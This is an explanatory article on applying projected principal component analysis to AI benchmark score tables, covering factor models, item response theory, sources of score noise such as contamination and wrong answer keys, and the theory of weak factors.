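# Finding a common capability or risk factor in noisy AI benchmark scores with projected principal components

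## Benchmark scores as shared ability plus noise

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish scores on many benchmarks with each new model, and a model that does well on one kind, such as mathematics, usually does well on others, such as coding. When many imperfect measurements move together like this, statisticians look for a small number of hidden quantities behind them. They often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of the scores that vary most. PCA works well only when the hidden quantity affects the scores more strongly than noise does. Projected PCA, a variant from high-dimensional econometrics, first averages out some of the noise using known characteristics of the things measured, such as a benchmark's subject or answer format, and then estimates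 the common quantity. No published study appears to have applied it to AI benchmarks, so its use there is a proposal.

AI benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

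### The score matrix and the factor model

Arrange the scores in a table with one row per benchmark and one column per AI model. This is the score matrix, with p rows and T columns, and y(i,t) is the score of model t on benchmark i after subtracting that benchmark's mean. The simplest factor model splits each entry in two:

y(i,t) = loading(i) × factor(t) + noise(i,t)

The factor is a single unobserved number for each model, provisionally called its ability. The loading is how strongly a benchmark's scores depend on the factor. The noise term, also called idiosyncratic noise, covers everything else that affects a score, including real skills that only one benchmark tests, as well as marking errors and luck.

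With K factors the first term becomes a sum, loading(i,1) × factor(1,t) + … + loading(i,K) × factor(K,t). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the whole table as B = LF + E, where L is a p × K matrix of loadings, F is a K × T matrix of factor values, and E is a matrix of errors. The data do not determine L and F uniquely. Doubling every loading and halving every factor value leaves LF unchanged, so analysts usually set the variance of each factor to one. Rotating two or more factors into one another also leaves the fit unchanged, so the names people give to individual factors are partly a matter of choice.

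### Principal components on a small table

In an invented table of four benchmarks and five models, the hidden abilities of models A to E are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The loadings are 10 for maths, 6 for science, 8 for coding and 2 for reading, and each score also includes a few points of noise.

| Benchmark | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32 | 37 | 51 | 62 | 68 | 50 |
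| Science | 47 | 57 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 60 |
| Coding | 32 | 35 | 41 | 55 | 62 | 45 |
| Reading | 69 | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 | 75 |

The covariance of two benchmarks measures how much their scores vary together across models. Model A scored 18 points below the maths mean and 13 below the science mean, and the product of those two deviations is 234. The products for all five models add up to 565, and dividing by four (the number of models less one) gives a covariance of 141.3. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. The covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of benchmarks, with each benchmark's variance on the diagonal.

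| | Maths | Science | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 240.5 | 141.3 | 196.5 | 38.8 |
| Science | 141.3 | 94.0 | 119.5 | 33.3 |
| Coding | 196.5 | 119.5 | 168.5 | 31.5 |
| Reading | 38.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 | 21.5 |

PCA finds the four weights, with squares adding up to one, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. These weights form the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector gives the same list of weights times a constant, called the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the weighted sum. The second eigenvector gives the most variable sum among weights at right angles to the first, and each later one does the same among weights at right angles to all earlier ones.

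In the invented table, the leading weights are 0.69, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.12. The true loadings, rescaled to the same length, are 0.70, 0.42, 0.56 and 0.14. The eigenvalue is 498, so the first component accounts for 95% of the total variance of 524.5 (the sum of the diagonal). The weighted sums, also rescaled, give the five models estimated abilities of −1.8, −1.1, −0.2, 1.1 and 2.0. PCA recovered both the loadings and the abilities quite well from twenty noisy numbers because the signal was large.

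### Shared variance and total variance

Common-factor analysis, the older tradition in psychology, models only the variance that benchmarks share, whereas PCA summarises variance from any source. If the factors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance matrix under the factor model is the loading matrix times its transpose, plus a diagonal matrix containing each benchmark's noise variance. Only the first part contributes to the off-diagonal entries, so a factor analyst fits the loadings to the covariances between benchmarks and attributes each benchmark's remaining variance to noise. A benchmark's communality is the share of its variance that the factors explain, which is about 98% for maths and 44% for reading in the invented table.

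Suppose the noise in the reading test had a standard deviation of 30 points. The noise variance of 900 would exceed any variance the common ability contributes, and the first principal component would be little more than the reading score. Factor analysis would assign the 900 to a noise term specific to reading. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose factor analysis over PCA for this reason when they studied 60 models on 44 tasks. Kearns argues that PCA, read as a factor model, in effect sets the benchmark-specific error to zero, so the ability estimates have to absorb each benchmark's quirks of format and phrasing.

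The size of this problem depends on the data. If every benchmark has the same noise variance, the noise raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the two methods agree given enough models. Standardising the scores first also removes the most obvious imbalances. Factor analysis has its own drawback, since it must estimate a separate noise variance for every benchmark, possibly from only a few dozen models.

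### Item response theory

Both methods treat a score as a straight-line function of ability. That cannot hold near 0% or 100%, and it makes little sense for a single question, which a model either passes or fails. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, instead models the probability of a correct answer. In its two-parameter form, the log-odds of a correct answer are a × (θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The Rasch model is the special case where every item has the same discrimination. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same log-odds as discrimination × ability + easiness. This is a one-factor model with discrimination as the loading, passed through a curve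 that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

Two further parameters set the ends of the curve. A floor accounts for lucky guesses, 25% on a question with four options, and a ceiling accounts for items that even the strongest model is marked wrong on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and acknowledges that one number is a simplification. Scores saturate near the ends of the curve. With a slope of one, an extra unit of ability lifts a model from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A benchmark's PCA loading therefore shrinks as models approach the top or bottom of the scale. Analysts often take the log-odds of the scores before running PCA, which straightens the curve but also magnifies the noise in scores near the ends.

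### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise is sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger pool and gives the standard error of a pass rate s on n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). For 200 questions at 50% correct, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about seven points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

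How much of this error matters depends on which accuracy one wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Only estimates of the second have to allow for luck in which questions were picked. In a factor analysis, part of that luck cancels anyway because all the models answer the same questions. If the questions picked are unusually hard, scores fall across the benchmark's whole row, and subtracting the row mean removes that shared drop.

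Wrong answer keys are common even in prominent benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the ceiling parameter to search seven benchmarks for likely wrong keys, meaning questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were wrong according to an AI referee. Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules or were copied from older datasets. Such errors add noise and also weaken the benchmark's loading,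 because they penalise the models most likely to answer correctly.

Wording is another source of noise. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rephrased each problem about twenty times while keeping its answer fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording. Its score fell to 38.2% when a problem counted as solved only if Phi-4 got every version right, and rose to 99.2% when one correct version was enough. These are extremes over many attempts, so there may be no single rewording that gives a score near 38%, but they show that many individual passes and failures depend on phrasing.

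When answers are free text, another AI model often marks them, and its verdicts also depend on how its instructions are phrased. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five AI judges the same marking instructions in five equivalent wordings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.89 between repeated runs of one wording, but across wordings it averaged 0.40 over eight kinds of judgment. Agreement across wordings was higher for checking whether an answer followed from a given text (0.69) than for rating open-ended replies (0.28). In some settings, changing the wording reversed the ranking of the models being tested.

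Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, pushes scores only upward. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained models on the private facts needed for half of a set of new tasks and withheld those needed for the other half. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The effect can be larger outside the laboratory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before their final training as assistants) on 20 benchmarks and gave no credit for items that a model could write out in full without being shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. Because such a leak raises one model's scores on several benchmarks at once, it breaks the assumption that noise is independent from row to row, and the ability estimated by PCA may include the effect of the leak.

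### Why people want one number

Models soon score near the top of any single benchmark, so Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to compare them over longer periods. Regulators could use such a measure too. Kearns points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists indicators and benchmarks among the ways to decide whether it does. A safety team would also like to know whether failures on separate tests of deception, bias and dangerous advice reflect one common tendency or several unrelated ones. However, the underlying benchmarks are poor. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons, and that about half tested abstract notions such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without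 a clear and uncontested definition.

The plain average is the obvious single number to use, and it is often a decent one when every model has taken every test. But it gives a noisy or saturated benchmark the same weight as an informative one, and it counts a skill five times if five benchmarks test it. Missing scores cause a bigger problem. In the invented example, model C averages 56.5 and model B averages 51.5. If nobody had run C on reading, the easiest of the four tests, C's average would be 50.0, below B's, even though C beat B on all three remaining tests.

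An average can also hide a real difference between models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two models whose totals differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, although one is better at the order of adjectives and the other at logical deduction. A one-factor estimate would hide this difference too. A strong common factor also doesn't prove that a single underlying ability exists. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the same pattern would appear if developers worked on every skill at once.

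### Where the signal may be weak

Across a wide range of models, the general factor is large and ordinary PCA finds it. This is harder when the models are close in ability, as the leading models of a single season might be. If we shrink the abilities in the invented table tenfold, to between −0.2 and 0.2, and keep the same loadings and noise, the first component still accounts for 68% of the variance. However, its correlation with true ability is only 0.16 in absolute value, and it puts models B and D at opposite ends, with the best and worst models between them. It reflects noise in maths that happened to run opposite to the noise in reading across these five models. A large first component alone is therefore not evidence of a common factor.

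Second factors are weak because they describe what remains after general ability has accounted for most of the variance, and they often load on only a few benchmarks. Epoch AI's second component, which separated models good at acting as agents from those good at vision and mathematics, was barely larger than the second component of random data of the same shape.

Rare harmful behaviours may be the hardest case. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts will show no misbehaviour in 13% of tests with 200 prompts. A 1% model and a 2% model differ by one percentage point, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points. Because the S-shaped curve is much flatter at a rate of 1% than at 50%, a small change in the underlying tendency moves the score about 25 times less, while the sampling error is only five times smaller. Signal strength, the sum of a factor's squared loadings in units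 of the noise variance, is therefore about 25 times lower for the same number of prompts. A safety team would need about 5,000 prompts at a 1% rate to learn as much as it would from 200 prompts at 50%.

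## The theory of projected principal components

Projected PCA comes from finance, where analysts follow hundreds of stocks but have few usable observations of each. They prefer short windows because a stock's response to market-wide forces drifts over the years. Three years of monthly returns give only 36 observations. Ordinary PCA estimates every loading from those observations alone, with an error that shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of observations. *Projected Principal Component Analysis in Factor Models* (Fan, Liao and Wang, 2016) also uses known facts about each company, such as its size. In AI evaluation, the models correspond to the observations, and there may be only a few dozen of them, while they answer thousands of questions.

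### The estimator, step by step

In the method's notation, the factor model is Y = ΛF' + U, where Y is the score matrix after subtracting row means, Λ contains the loadings, F contains the factor values with one row per model, and U is the noise. F' is F with its rows and columns swapped. For now, we assume that we know K, the number of factors.

The method starts by splitting each loading into a part that the benchmark's characteristics explain and a remainder:

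loading(i,k) = g_k(X_i) + γ(i,k)

X_i lists the d characteristics of benchmark i, such as its subject and answer format. The function g_k is unknown, and the remainder γ(i,k) averages zero and is unrelated to the characteristics. Connor and Linton's earlier model of stock returns assumed that characteristics determine the loadings completely. Including a remainder is more realistic for benchmarks too, since two multiple-choice science tests can differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. In matrix form, the loadings are Λ = G(X) + Γ.

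The analyst then approximates each g_k with a weighted sum of basis functions, which are simple functions such as powers of x or splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials). Fan and colleagues assume that the effects of different characteristics add together, so using J basis functions for each of d characteristics requires only Jd functions. Evaluating these functions for every benchmark gives a table Φ with p rows and Jd columns. A yes-or-no characteristic needs only one column of zeros and ones, and a column of ones allows for a loading that all benchmarks share.

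From Φ comes the projection matrix:

P = Φ(Φ'Φ)⁻¹Φ'

Least-squares regression also uses P to turn data into fitted values, so computing PY means regressing each AI model's p scores on the benchmarks' characteristics and replacing each score with its fitted value. If the only characteristic is a category, the fitted value is the model's average score in that category. The remainder Γ and noise unrelated to the characteristics largely cancel in the regression, which leaves PY ≈ G(X)F'.

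PCA then runs on these fitted values instead of the raw scores. The estimated factors, F̂, are the K leading eigenvectors of the T × T matrix Y'PY, multiplied by √T so that each factor has a mean square of one. In *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices*, Fan, Liao and Liu (2015) describe the procedure as a regression followed by PCA and note that the regression can be an ordinary linear one.

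The remainder can still be recovered. Regressing the original scores on the estimated factors gives the full loadings, Λ̂ = YF̂/T. These are the sum of an explained part, PYF̂/T, and an unexplained part, (I − P)YF̂/T, where I is the identity matrix.

### The average score as the simplest case

Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with a case simple enough to solve by hand. There is one factor, and g is a positive constant β, so all benchmarks have the same loading apart from their remainders:

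y(i,t) = β f(t) + γ(i) f(t) + u(i,t)

The only basis function is a column of ones. Projection therefore replaces every score of model t with that model's average over the benchmarks:

ȳ(t) = β f(t) + γ̄ f(t) + ū(t)

Both γ̄ and ū(t) are averages of p quantities with mean zero, so they shrink like 1/√p. If we ignore them, we can estimate β by the square root of the average of ȳ(t)² over the models, and each factor value by ȳ(t) divided by that estimate. The eigenvectors give the same answer, because in this case Y'PY equals p times ȳȳ', where ȳ is the column of averages, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to ȳ. Both estimates improve as benchmarks are added, even with only five or ten models.

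The mean benchmark score is thus the simplest projected principal component, apart from a change of scale. It can do much better than ordinary PCA when the signal is small. In the invented table with abilities shrunk tenfold, PCA's leading component had a correlation of only 0.16 with true ability. The averages of the same scores, after subtracting row means, are −0.8, −0.15, −1.0, 0.15 and 1.8 for models A to E. These averages have a correlation of 0.78 with true ability, and only model C is out of order. Adding the maths and reading scores cancels much of the noise that distorted PCA's component. This example shows how averaging can help, but one draw of noise on four benchmarks is little evidence of how often it does.

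The same table also shows that projection can fail when basis functions are added, because each one lets noise through in another direction. Suppose the analyst adds a characteristic for whether a benchmark is technical. Maths, science and coding fall into one category and reading into the other. Projection now averages the three technical scores but leaves reading unchanged, because it is alone in its category. Reading is the noisiest of the four benchmarks, so the leading component follows it again, and the correlation with ability drops to 0.23 in absolute value.

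Averaging works only if β differs from zero. That is a safe assumption for general ability, but not for a factor that raises some scores and lowers others. A plain average would cancel most of a contrast like Epoch AI's second component. To recover the contrast, an analyst has to include a characteristic that separates the benchmarks at one end of it from those at the other.

Other preset weights can replace equal ones. Fan and Liao (2019), in *Learning Latent Factors from Diversified Projections*, estimate factors as weighted averages instead of using eigenvectors. Their estimate is f̂(t) = W'y(t)/p, where y(t) is the column of scores for model t and each column of W is a set of weights. The weights must be spread over many units and independent of the noise. They also must not average the factors away, which means that W'Λ/p must have rank K and its smallest singular value must not approach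 zero too fast. The analyst can use more sets of weights than there are factors, so overestimating K does less damage than in ordinary PCA.

Fan and Liao recommend taking the weights from characteristics, from loadings estimated in an earlier period, from the first observation, or from a standard table of plus and minus ones used in experimental design. To apply the earlier-period option to AI evaluation, an evaluator could estimate the benchmarks' loadings on ability from a wide range of last year's models, then use those loadings to weight the scores of this year's closely matched leaders. This works only if the benchmarks still separate models in the same way.

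### What the method assumes

The central condition, genuine projection, requires all eigenvalues of Λ'PΛ/p to stay between two positive constants as p grows. With one factor, Λ'PΛ/p is the average squared loading that the characteristics explain, so this average must not shrink toward zero as the suite grows. The condition fails if the characteristics are irrelevant. It also fails if the factor affects only a handful of benchmarks, even if the characteristics identify those benchmarks perfectly, because each new benchmark without the factor lowers the average.

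Fan, Li and Liao (2020), in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning*, call this condition relevance and pair it with orthogonality, E(u(i,t) | X_i) = 0, which means that the noise averages zero whatever a benchmark's characteristics are. If a developer had trained one model heavily on multiple-choice questions, that model's scores would rise on every multiple-choice benchmark. If answer format were one of the characteristics, the projection would not remove this effect.

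The remaining assumptions in Fan and colleagues concern the shape of the data:

- **Stationarity.** The factors and noise for each column, f(t) and u(t), have the same joint distribution for every t. Abilities that rise with release date break this.
- **Mixing.** Dependence between columns dies out exponentially as they get further apart, with a mixing coefficient α(T) < exp(−CT^r) for some positive C and r. For AI models, "further apart" needs an ordering, and release date is the natural one.
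- **Weakly dependent noise.** For any benchmark j, the sum over i of |E u(i,t)u(j,t)| stays below a constant however many benchmarks there are. Noise may be correlated within small clusters of related benchmarks, but not across the whole suite.
- **Thin tails.** Extreme values of the noise and factors are exponentially rare. Scores between 0% and 100% meet this condition automatically, although their log-odds may not.
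- **Fixed K and d.** The numbers of factors and characteristics do not grow with the table. There must also be at least K basis functions, and J must grow more slowly than √p.

The theory also needs two technical conditions. The columns of Φ must not nearly duplicate one another, or the regression becomes unstable. To tell the factors apart, F'F/T must be the identity matrix and Λ'PΛ must be a diagonal matrix with distinct entries. If two factors are equally strong after projection, they can still be estimated as a pair, but they can't be identified individually.

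### How quickly the errors shrink

Under these assumptions, the mean squared error of the estimated factors is of order J/p. This rate does not depend on the number of models, T, so adding benchmarks reduces the error even when T is fixed. Fan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary PCA, whose error is of order 1/p + 1/T². With ten models, the second term stays at about 1/100, times a constant, no matter how many benchmarks are added.

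In the simplest case, the noise is independent and equally large everywhere, so it spreads evenly over p directions, and P keeps only Jd of them. With 40 benchmarks and six basis functions, P keeps 15% of the noise's sum of squares on average. The share of the signal it keeps is the share of the squared loadings that the characteristics explain. Six random characteristics would explain about 15% of the squared loadings by chance, so projecting onto them would gain nothing. Projection helps to the extent that the share explained by the actual characteristics exceeds Jd/p.

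If each g_k is smooth, a sharper bound of 1/p + 1/J^κ applies to the factors, where κ is at least 4 and larger for smoother functions. Using more basis functions approximates g better but makes the estimated loadings noisier.

Projected PCA also estimates the explained part of the loadings more accurately, with a mean squared error of order J/(pT) + J²/p², compared with 1/T + 1/p for loadings from ordinary PCA. The unexplained part still has an error of order 1/T, because learning how an individual benchmark differs from others of its kind requires more models.

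For a leaderboard with 40 benchmarks and 60 models, 1/p = 0.025 and 1/T² = 0.0003, so the 1/T² term that projection removes is already negligible. With 16,000 test items and 15 models, 1/p is about 0.00006 and 1/T² is 0.0044, so the same term dominates. These figures are rough because the rates leave out constants, but they suggest that projection helps little with strong factors on an ordinary leaderboard. Any large gain there would have to come from factors so weak that ordinary PCA is near its detection threshold, a case that the comparison of rates does not cover.

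### Testing whether the characteristics explain the loadings

Fan and colleagues provide a test of G(X) = 0, the hypothesis that the characteristics explain none of the loadings. Projected PCA would be unreliable if that were true, so they take the loadings Λ̃ from ordinary PCA and compute

S_G = (1/p) tr(W₁Λ̃'PΛ̃), with W₁ = (Λ̃'Λ̃/p)⁻¹

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one factor, S_G is simply the share of the squared loadings that the basis functions explain. If the hypothesis is true, pS_G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with JdK degrees of freedom. For one factor, 40 benchmarks and six basis functions, the 5% critical value is 12.6, so the characteristics must explain at least 31% of the squared loadings to pass as relevant. With 1,000 test items, 1.3% would be enough.

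A general factor in benchmark data has mostly positive loadings, so if Φ includes a column of ones, S_G will reject the hypothesis whatever the other characteristics are. That rejection is correct, since averaging is a valid projection for such a factor, but it doesn't show whether the loadings depend on subject or format. Testing for that requires subtracting the mean loading first and leaving out the column of ones. A harder problem is that S_G relies on ordinary PCA having found the factor. If the factor is too weak for that, Λ̃ is mostly noise, and a failure to reject is weak evidence about the true loadings.

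The other test concerns Γ = 0, the hypothesis that the characteristics explain the loadings completely. It uses the factors and loadings from projected PCA:

S_Γ = tr(Λ̂'(I − P)Σ̂⁻¹(I − P)Λ̂)

Σ̂ is a diagonal matrix of estimated noise variances, so S_Γ adds up the squared unexplained loadings in units of noise variance. If the hypothesis is true, TS_Γ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with pK degrees of freedom. For one factor and 40 benchmarks, a TS_Γ above 55.8 is evidence of a remainder at the 5% level.

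Projected PCA can still be used if Γ = 0 is rejected, because it allows for a remainder. If the data are consistent with Γ = 0, the estimated g_k gives the loading of any benchmark from its characteristics alone, so an evaluator could predict how sharply a new benchmark would separate models before running any model on it.

The theory for both tests assumes normally distributed noise, and S_Γ also requires the noise to be independent across models and benchmarks. Both tests need more data than the estimator does. The number of models, T, must grow faster than √p(log p)², which is about 86 for p = 40 benchmarks and about 11,900 for p = 16,000 items. The constants are unknown, but a table of 15 models and thousands of items, where the estimator could help most, is far outside the range the theory covers for the tests.

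### Benchmarks, test items or models as the units

Each row of the table describes one unit, usually a benchmark or task when researchers apply factor analysis to AI. Maimon and colleagues, for example, treat tasks as the items of a psychological test and models as the people taking it. A table with a few dozen rows can support only a handful of basis functions.

Using single test items gives a much larger p. Some evidence suggests that an item's discrimination, which serves as its loading, is a lasting property that the item's characteristics can partly explain. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 122 models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable when the models were resampled or when each developer's models were left out in turn. *Joint Estimation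 of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that average discrimination varied by subject on MMLU, the older and easier version of the test. It was highest for high school government and politics, a miscellaneous category and high school psychology, and lowest for college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics.

The benchmark an item comes from is also informative about its loadings. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted a factor model to items from six benchmarks and found that the loadings formed blocks by benchmark. One factor was most prominent in GSM8K's maths problems, another in HellaSwag's questions about everyday procedures, and a third in TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

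If an item's source benchmark is the only characteristic, projection replaces each item's result with the model's average on that benchmark. The eigenvectors of Y'PY are then those of ordinary PCA on benchmark scores, with each benchmark weighted by its number of items. Ordinary PCA on a leaderboard is therefore already a projected PCA of the underlying items. Averaging removes most of the luck on single questions, but not the quirks that all of a benchmark's items share. To remove those as well, the analyst needs characteristics that cut across benchmarks.

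We can also transpose the table so that each row is an AI model. The estimated factor then has one value per benchmark, and each model's loading on it is that model's ability. Fan and colleagues describe the same switch of rows and columns for economic data. The characteristics become the models' size, training data and release date, and size at least has explanatory power. Kearns reports that in a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, a comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a straight line in log size would explain about half of that factor's variance.

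Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use a close relative of this approach on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They write a model's latent skills as

θ = α + β'x

where x contains observed features such as size and the number of training tokens, and α is an effect shared by all models in a family. This α resembles the remainder γ, but it belongs to the family, so two models with the same family, size and training tokens must have the same skills. Projected PCA would give every model its own remainder and allow curved effects of size. On the other hand, Cai and colleagues build in the S-shaped curve and a floor for lucky guesses, which projected PCA lacks.

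When the units are models, projection averages away whatever makes a model better or worse than others of its size and date. This suits a study of scaling trends. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model is unusually capable needs to estimate the part that projection removes, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of benchmarks.

### Choosing the characteristics

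The largest ready-made set of characteristics for test items is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate percentage measures how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

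GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Errors in the ratings weaken the projection, because they move part of the explained loading into the remainder. Orthogonality may also fail, because GPT-4o was one of the 15 models that the team tested. If it misread a question, the mistake could affect both the rating and its own score.

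Four basis functions for each of the 18 scales would make 72 columns, less than half a percent of the number of items (16,108). If the scales were instead averaged within each of 20 benchmarks, even one basis function per scale would span nearly all the available directions, and projection would remove almost nothing. An analyst working with benchmarks would first have to merge the scales into two or three groups. Some merging may also be sensible for items because, although most correlations between the scales are low or moderate, the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others.

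The demand levels do predict which questions a model gets right. According to the ADeLe Team, a predictor trained on them ranked a random success by GPT-4o above a random failure 88% of the time on familiar tasks and 85% of the time on tasks the predictor had not seen. But this does not show that the demand levels explain loadings. Projection needs characteristics that predict discrimination. Much of the predictive power presumably comes from difficulty, which affects all models, and subtracting each item's mean removes difficulty from the data.

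A question's discrimination can be harder to judge than its difficulty. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 language models and found that a model's direct estimate of a reading question's discrimination did not reliably predict the question's discrimination among human students. The result may not carry over to discrimination among AI models, but it is a reason to run S_G before trusting annotations.

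Difficulty still affects loadings indirectly, because they shrink near the ends of the score scale. Loadings should therefore be highest at intermediate demand levels. A straight line could miss this pattern entirely, so each demand scale probably needs at least a squared term.

The ADeLe Team objects to factor methods in general. A capability that every model has, or that none has, produces no variance and so no factor, and the factors change as new models arrive. The team points out that different studies of language models have found three factors, one factor or two components, depending on the models and benchmarks. Its own method uses only one model's results at a time and defines that model's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

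This objection also applies to projected PCA, since projection changes how much noise enters the estimate but still finds factors in the differences between models. The ADeLe method is better for learning whether a given model can handle a given level of demand, but it cannot show by itself whether abilities rise and fall together across models, which is what a common factor describes.

Each choice of characteristics keeps some differences between models and averages away others:

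| Characteristics | What projection keeps | What it averages away |
|---|---|---|
| Column of ones only | The average score | Contrasts between kinds of test |
| Source benchmark, for items | Each benchmark's average, including its quirks | Luck on single questions |
| Subject | Strengths in particular subjects | Quirks of single benchmarks, if several cover each subject |
| Answer format | Skill at each format, including guessing | Differences between subjects |
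| Skill demands | Strengths that follow the rubrics | Skills that the rubrics omit |
| Size and date, for models | The trend with scale and time | Each model's departure from the trend |

The characteristics must not contain the noise that projection is supposed to remove. In their study of stock returns, Fan and colleagues calculated each company's characteristics from data before the period they analysed. An evaluator could likewise describe an item by its pass rate among last year's models. The pass rate among the models under study would be unsuitable because it includes the same lucky guesses and marking errors as the scores.

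## The theory of weak signals

Projection should help most when a factor is too weak for ordinary PCA to find. The error rates of projected PCA do not show when a factor is that weak, because they are derived by assuming that the share of benchmarks the factor affects does not shrink toward zero as more are added. For weaker factors, statisticians have worked out when ordinary PCA fails, and the same mathematics shows how much projection can help.

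### Factor strength

A factor's signal strength is the sum of its squared loadings across the benchmarks. Suppose this sum grows like p^α, where p is the number of benchmarks. The exponent α is called the factor strength. A strong factor has α = 1, so doubling the number of benchmarks doubles the signal strength. A weak factor has α below 1, and at α = 0 the signal strength stays bounded however many benchmarks we add.

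*TransPCA for Large-dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between weak factors that affect every variable slightly and those that affect only a subset. With 10,000 test items and α = 1/2, the squared loadings add up to about 100. The factor could have a loading of 1 on 100 items and 0 on the rest, or a loading of 0.1 on every item.

α describes how a factor's sum of squared loadings grows as benchmarks are added, so a single table has no α. A sum of 10 over 100 benchmarks fits α = 1/2, since √100 = 10, but it also fits α = 1 with an average squared loading of 0.1. These two cases can be distinguished only as the suite grows, and α depends on which benchmarks people add. If developers keep adding only coding benchmarks, a factor that affects only tests of deception gets no stronger, and its α is 0.

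### How weak a factor PCA can estimate

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the table grows. Onatski (2012), in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, proved that PCA is inconsistent for factors that do not clearly dominate the noise, which corresponds to α = 0, and derived formulas for the size of the error. Onatski (2007) had treated the simpler case of independent, normally distributed noise, where the estimates in large tables follow a bell curve centred on the wrong value.

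An inconsistent estimate can still be useful. At α = 0, the signal strength S stays bounded, so even someone who knew every loading could not recover the factor exactly. With independent noise of equal variance, their best estimate would weight each score by its benchmark's loading, and its correlation with the factor would be √(S/(S + 1)), which is 0.71 for S = 1 and 0.95 for S = 10.

For stronger factors, Bai and Ng (2021) showed in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* that PCA estimates are asymptotically normal when α is above 1/2. As the sample grows, the distribution of the errors approaches a bell curve around zero, so an analyst can calculate confidence intervals. In Bai and Ng's simulations with 100 units and 100 observations, PCA captured 71% of the variation in the smallest of three factors when loadings were strong, but only 11% when they were weaker. Ten times as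 many observations raised the 11% to only 23%.

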